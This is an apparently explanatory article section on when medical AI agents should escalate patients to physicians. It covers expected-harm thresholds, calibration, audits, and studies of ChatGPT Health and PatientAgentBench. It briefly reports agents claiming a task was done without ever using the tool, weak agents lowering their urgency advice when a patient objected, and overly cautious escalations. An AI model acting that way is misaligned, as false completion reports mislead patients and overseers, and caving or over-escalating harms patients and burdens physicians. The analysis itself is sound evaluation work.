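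Suppose the AI estimates a 2% chance of error for each of two patients, one with acne and one with chest pain. As in the earlier comparison of expected harm, a wrong decision means the loss of one healthy day for the patient with acne and 365 for the patient with chest pain. A review counts as a loss of 0.1 healthy days in either case.

| | Acne cream | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 2% | 2% |
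| Expected harm of acting alone | 0.02 days | 7.3 days |
| Cost of review and delay | 0.1 days | 0.1 days |
| Highest acceptable probability of error | 10% | 0.03% |
| Decision | Act | Escalate |

The AI is equally unsure about both patients, but it should treat the acne and hand over the chest pain.

This version of the rule assumes that the physician corrects every error. If she corrects only 40%, review prevents less harm, and the acceptable probability of error rises to 25% for acne and 0.07% for chest pain. The loss from delay is also far greater than 0.1 days if the patient with chest pain has to wait two hours for somebody to read a message. The AI should therefore tell him to call an ambulance immediately, and should inform the physician afterwards.

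### How many cases to escalate

An AI can only estimate *p*, so it will escalate some patients unnecessarily and miss others. Suppose 10,000 people use a service and 2% of them, or 200, need a physician. The developer can choose between two settings. One escalates 95% of those who need a physician and 10% of those who don't. The more cautious one escalates 99% of those who need a physician and 25% of those who don't.

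| | 95% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated and needed a physician | 190 | 198 |
| Missed | 10 | 2 |
| Escalated unnecessarily | 980 | 2,450 |
| Total for physicians to review | 1,170 | 2,648 |

The cautious setting catches eight more patients but requires 1,478 more reviews, or about 185 for each additional patient. If a review counts as 0.1 days of harm, the setting is worthwhile only when missing a case does more than about 18 days of harm. It would be right for chest pain but wasteful for acne. In Utah, physicians considered about a third of the escalations by Doctronic's AI overly cautious.

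Unnecessary escalations can also lead to missed problems. At the first setting, about one in six escalated patients needs a physician, and at the second only one in 13. A physician who has just approved a dozen harmless cases may not read the thirteenth carefully, and may miss a problem that the AI was right to escalate. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians left many red alerts unresolved until the company coached them.

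### Measuring doubt

The software needs a usable measure of uncertainty to decide which cases to escalate. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so it is correct in about 90% of the cases where it gives its answer a 90% probability.

A model used to escalate cases has to be calibrated, and it also has to give higher probabilities to the patients who need a physician. If 2% of patients need one, a model that gives every patient a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it provides no basis for choosing which patients to escalate.

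Chatbots' confidence ratings can be a very poor guide to which cases need a physician. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which each chatbot rated the urgency of 112 psychiatric vignettes and its confidence in each answer. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots judged less urgent than they were. A rule that escalated every answer with less than high confidence would have sent about 73 cases to a physician and caught none of the 23. Adjusting the scale can't fix this, because the dangerous answers have the same rating as nearly all the good ones.

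Asking a model to describe its confidence in a word is a crude method. Developers have others, such as comparing the model's answers to the same question over several runs, but this would miss many of the errors in *CliniCARE-Bench*, where models often gave the same wrong answer every time.

Researchers in *selective prediction* study systems that are allowed to decline to answer. They compare a system's *coverage*, the share of cases it handles, with its error rate on those cases. In the example above, the first setting has 88% coverage and misses a patient in 0.11% of the cases it handles. The cautious setting has 74% coverage and a miss rate of 0.03%. Two equally accurate models can differ greatly on this measure, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did in Scale AI's tests.

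*Learning to defer* also takes into account whether the physician would do better than the AI. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of being right about a photograph of a rash, and a physician looking at the same photograph has an 88% chance. Referring that case gains nothing. On a blood-pressure renewal, the AI may have a 97% chance of being right, while a physician who can open the whole record and phone the patient has a 99.5% chance. A rule based only on the AI's chance of being right would refer the rash and keep the renewal, even though the physician is more likely than the AI to be right only about the renewal.

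To learn such a rule, a system needs many cases that include the AI's decision, a physician's decision and a trustworthy correct answer. Pilots rarely collect all three. The rule is also fitted to the physicians in those cases, so it may stop working when the clinic hires new physicians or doubles the caseload of its current ones.

### Errors the system doesn't recognize

With all of these methods, a system can't refer an error it doesn't recognize. The model that never opened the letter with the potassium result has only information that makes the man look like an ordinary patient with normal blood tests. Its confidence may even be well calibrated for patients who look like him.

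Adding a second AI to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe the problem of shared mistakes in AI judges that send difficult cases to a specialist or clinician. In the evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system, the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and a panel of several models did no better than the best single judge. Two treatment agents that read the same incomplete record would probably also share errors.

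Physicians can therefore find out how many cases an AI has missed only by checking some that it didn't escalate. They should choose these cases at random, because any other method finds mainly the kinds of error that somebody already suspects. Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend analysing extra samples of high-risk cases separately. As in any check on the AI, the auditors should have the full record and not see the AI's verdict first.

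These audits have to be large. At the first setting in the example, the AI handles 8,830 cases alone and ten of them are misses. A 5% audit covers about 442 cases and has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.68% on the miss rate, or about 60 misses among the 8,830. Doctronic's last phase relies on monthly samples of a similar share, so it could take many months to learn whether the AI is missing patients.

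### The test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that can advise people how urgently they need care. It had no physician to escalate cases to, so its equivalent of escalation was to tell users to see one. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well it did this.

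The team at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 30 scenarios, each in a version with only symptoms and history and a version that added findings such as test results. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex, whether a relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. In each of the 960 resulting responses, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

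In the cases with one clearly correct answer, its advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). Its advice was too urgent in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (64.8%), though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. The 52% miss rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, but one asthma case shows that it can recognize a danger sign and still not escalate. The model noticed that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood and called this an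 early sign of poor breathing, but argued that it didn't prove immediate danger.

The results for suicidal patients are more worrying. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show them a banner with a crisis line. When a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the same message included normal blood test results, the banner appeared in none. It appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. Normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, and a danger sign this clear should be among the easiest triggers to get right.

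### OpenAI's reply and a retest

An OpenAI spokesperson said the study didn't represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Medical Economics reports that OpenAI argued it had built the service for conversations, not single prompts, and was limiting the release while safety work continued. The peer review file shows that one of the journal's referees had already objected to the fixed answer categories. The study's supplementary information identifies the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model far from OpenAI's best.

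In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined the objection about format. They gave six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and other details. They used either the original wording or a patient-style rewrite with the same facts, and asked for either a single category or an ordinary reply. Two AI judges sorted the ordinary replies into the four categories. The table shows how often the models gave advice that was not urgent enough on the four emergency vignettes.

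| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Category, under the original rules | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary reply | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Category | 21% |
| Patient's own style | Ordinary reply | 50% |

The rate was highest in the most natural format, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. But in every miss in that format, the judges classified the advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", though the models had typically told the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately and going to an emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't measure them. Sixty percent of all the ordinary replies to patient-style messages made urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A physician on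 the team who checked a sample considered most of the advice safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the rate of missed emergencies depends heavily on the answer format. Their conclusion is convincing, although they tested the models directly rather than ChatGPT Health, and changing the format meant generating new advice as well as scoring it differently. Their results don't explain away the missing crisis banners, because a banner's presence or absence can be observed directly.

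Conditional advice is also less useful to an autonomous system than to a person reading a chatbot's answer. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is sensible advice for someone with test strips at home. Software that manages the patient must decide whether to alert a physician now, and if it waits, it must check the result later. It is therefore fair to test a model by making it choose a category, but unfair to forbid it to ask questions first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's answers in advance so that a model can ask before it decides.

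Newer models still miss some urgent cases. According to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. OpenAI said in June that GPT-5.5 Instant had improved at recognizing when people may need urgent care, and its next models may have improved further. But even ChatGPT-5.5's 8% miss rate in high-risk cases would be far too high for a system whose answers no doctor checks.

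### PatientAgentBench

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that can show whether an agent asks the right questions before it acts, which a test of single messages can't do. A team at Amazon released the benchmark in July 2026. A language model plays a patient with a medical record, a reason for getting in touch and a personality, such as anxious, terse or skeptical. The agent being tested can see the record but has to find out what the patient wants. It can use 15 tools to book appointments, request refills, message the patient's doctor or put the patient in a queue for a video visit.

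The team ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six aspects, using 102 criteria that clinicians helped develop. A score of 3 was a pass. The triage score covers whether the agent asked enough questions, judged the condition sensibly and recommended the right level of care. These are the pass rates of five of the models.

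| Model | Completing the task | Clinical safety | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 56% | 32% |

All ten models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worst when a patient with serious problems asked for something routine. For example, a patient who asks to change pharmacies may have suicidal thoughts on record and worsening symptoms. The models often made such changes without asking any clinical questions. This is a bad sign for refill services, where every request looks routine and the AI's main job is to notice the few that aren't.

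Agents also did worse at triaging terse, stoic and skeptical patients, who are probably less likely to ask for a doctor. When a patient objected to a correct escalation, the weakest agents sometimes switched to recommending less urgent care.

An agent can fail triage just by asking too few questions, so a failed score doesn't necessarily mean that a patient with an emergency went home. The team also deliberately made two-thirds of the scenarios complicated, so the rates don't apply to an ordinary week. The judges may be somewhat strict, since they rated triage about half a point lower than clinicians did on the 75 conversations that both scored. Their scores were within one point of the clinicians' 84% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a five-point scale. The judges are also the two models that ranked highest overall.

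Vatanparvar and colleagues then rewrote one agent's instructions so that it screened patients before acting, which raised its pass rates to nearly 99% on every aspect. If that holds up, much of the problem can be fixed by changing the instructions. But they used the same benchmark to write the new instructions and to measure the improvement, so part of the gain may come from fitting the instructions to the benchmark's judges. The agent still needs to be tested on other cases, with clinicians grading its responses.

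### When the case reaches a physician

A correct escalation protects the patient only if a physician understands it and responds in time. No published test of escalation appears to have measured whether physicians do this.

The physician needs to know why the AI stopped. The reason is somewhere in the transcript of the interview, but the physicians overseeing AMIE found its long notes tiring to read. A short message would be better. For the man on lisinopril, the AI could write that he has three tablets left, that his readings average 152 over 94, and that it can't find the result of the blood test he had last week at an urgent-care centre. The message should probably put these facts before any recommendation, since physicians tend to accept an AI's suggestion once they have seen it.

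Doctronic's agreement gives few details about how cases are escalated to a physician. The company must train its physicians in the program, give pharmacists a direct way to reach them, and log every decision for human review. The agreement provides for "immediate physician attention" in urgent cases but sets no time limit. Doctronic has to measure waiting times only in the last phase, and the measure is the average speed of renewals, which barely reflects the few urgent cases. Utah normally expects telehealth providers to be able to refer patients appropriately, and the agreement treats following the escalation procedure as meeting that duty.

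How quickly a human must respond depends on the case. A person with suicidal thoughts needs a response within minutes, someone taking their last apixaban tablet tonight needs one today, and a patient with acne can wait until next week. A single queue in order of arrival would make the first two wait too long.

The number of escalations also determines how long the queue gets. If the 10,000 cases in the earlier example arrive over 30 days and each review takes ten minutes, the first setting creates 6.5 hours of work a day and the cautious one 14.7. One physician working eight hours a day could keep up with the first setting. At the cautious setting, the backlog would grow by about 40 patients a day and reach 280 after a week, and patients who need a physician would have to wait in it. A setting that catches more patients can therefore leave them worse off unless the clinic hires another physician.

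An agent may also fail to deliver the message. In PatientAgentBench, the weakest models sometimes told patients that a task was done without ever having used the tool for it. A patient who believes a doctor knows about his chest pain may stop looking for help. The software should therefore wait until a physician accepts the case before telling the patient that a physician has it, and a separate program should raise an alarm if no physician accepts it.

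A service that runs at night also needs a plan for when no physician is available. For suicidal thoughts or chest pain, the software can immediately give the crisis line or emergency number. Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend a fixed rule for giving crisis information, so that it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Refills are less straightforward. Doctronic's agreement includes no fallback for a patient whose apixaban runs out on a Saturday night, and its AI can't issue a few days' supply.
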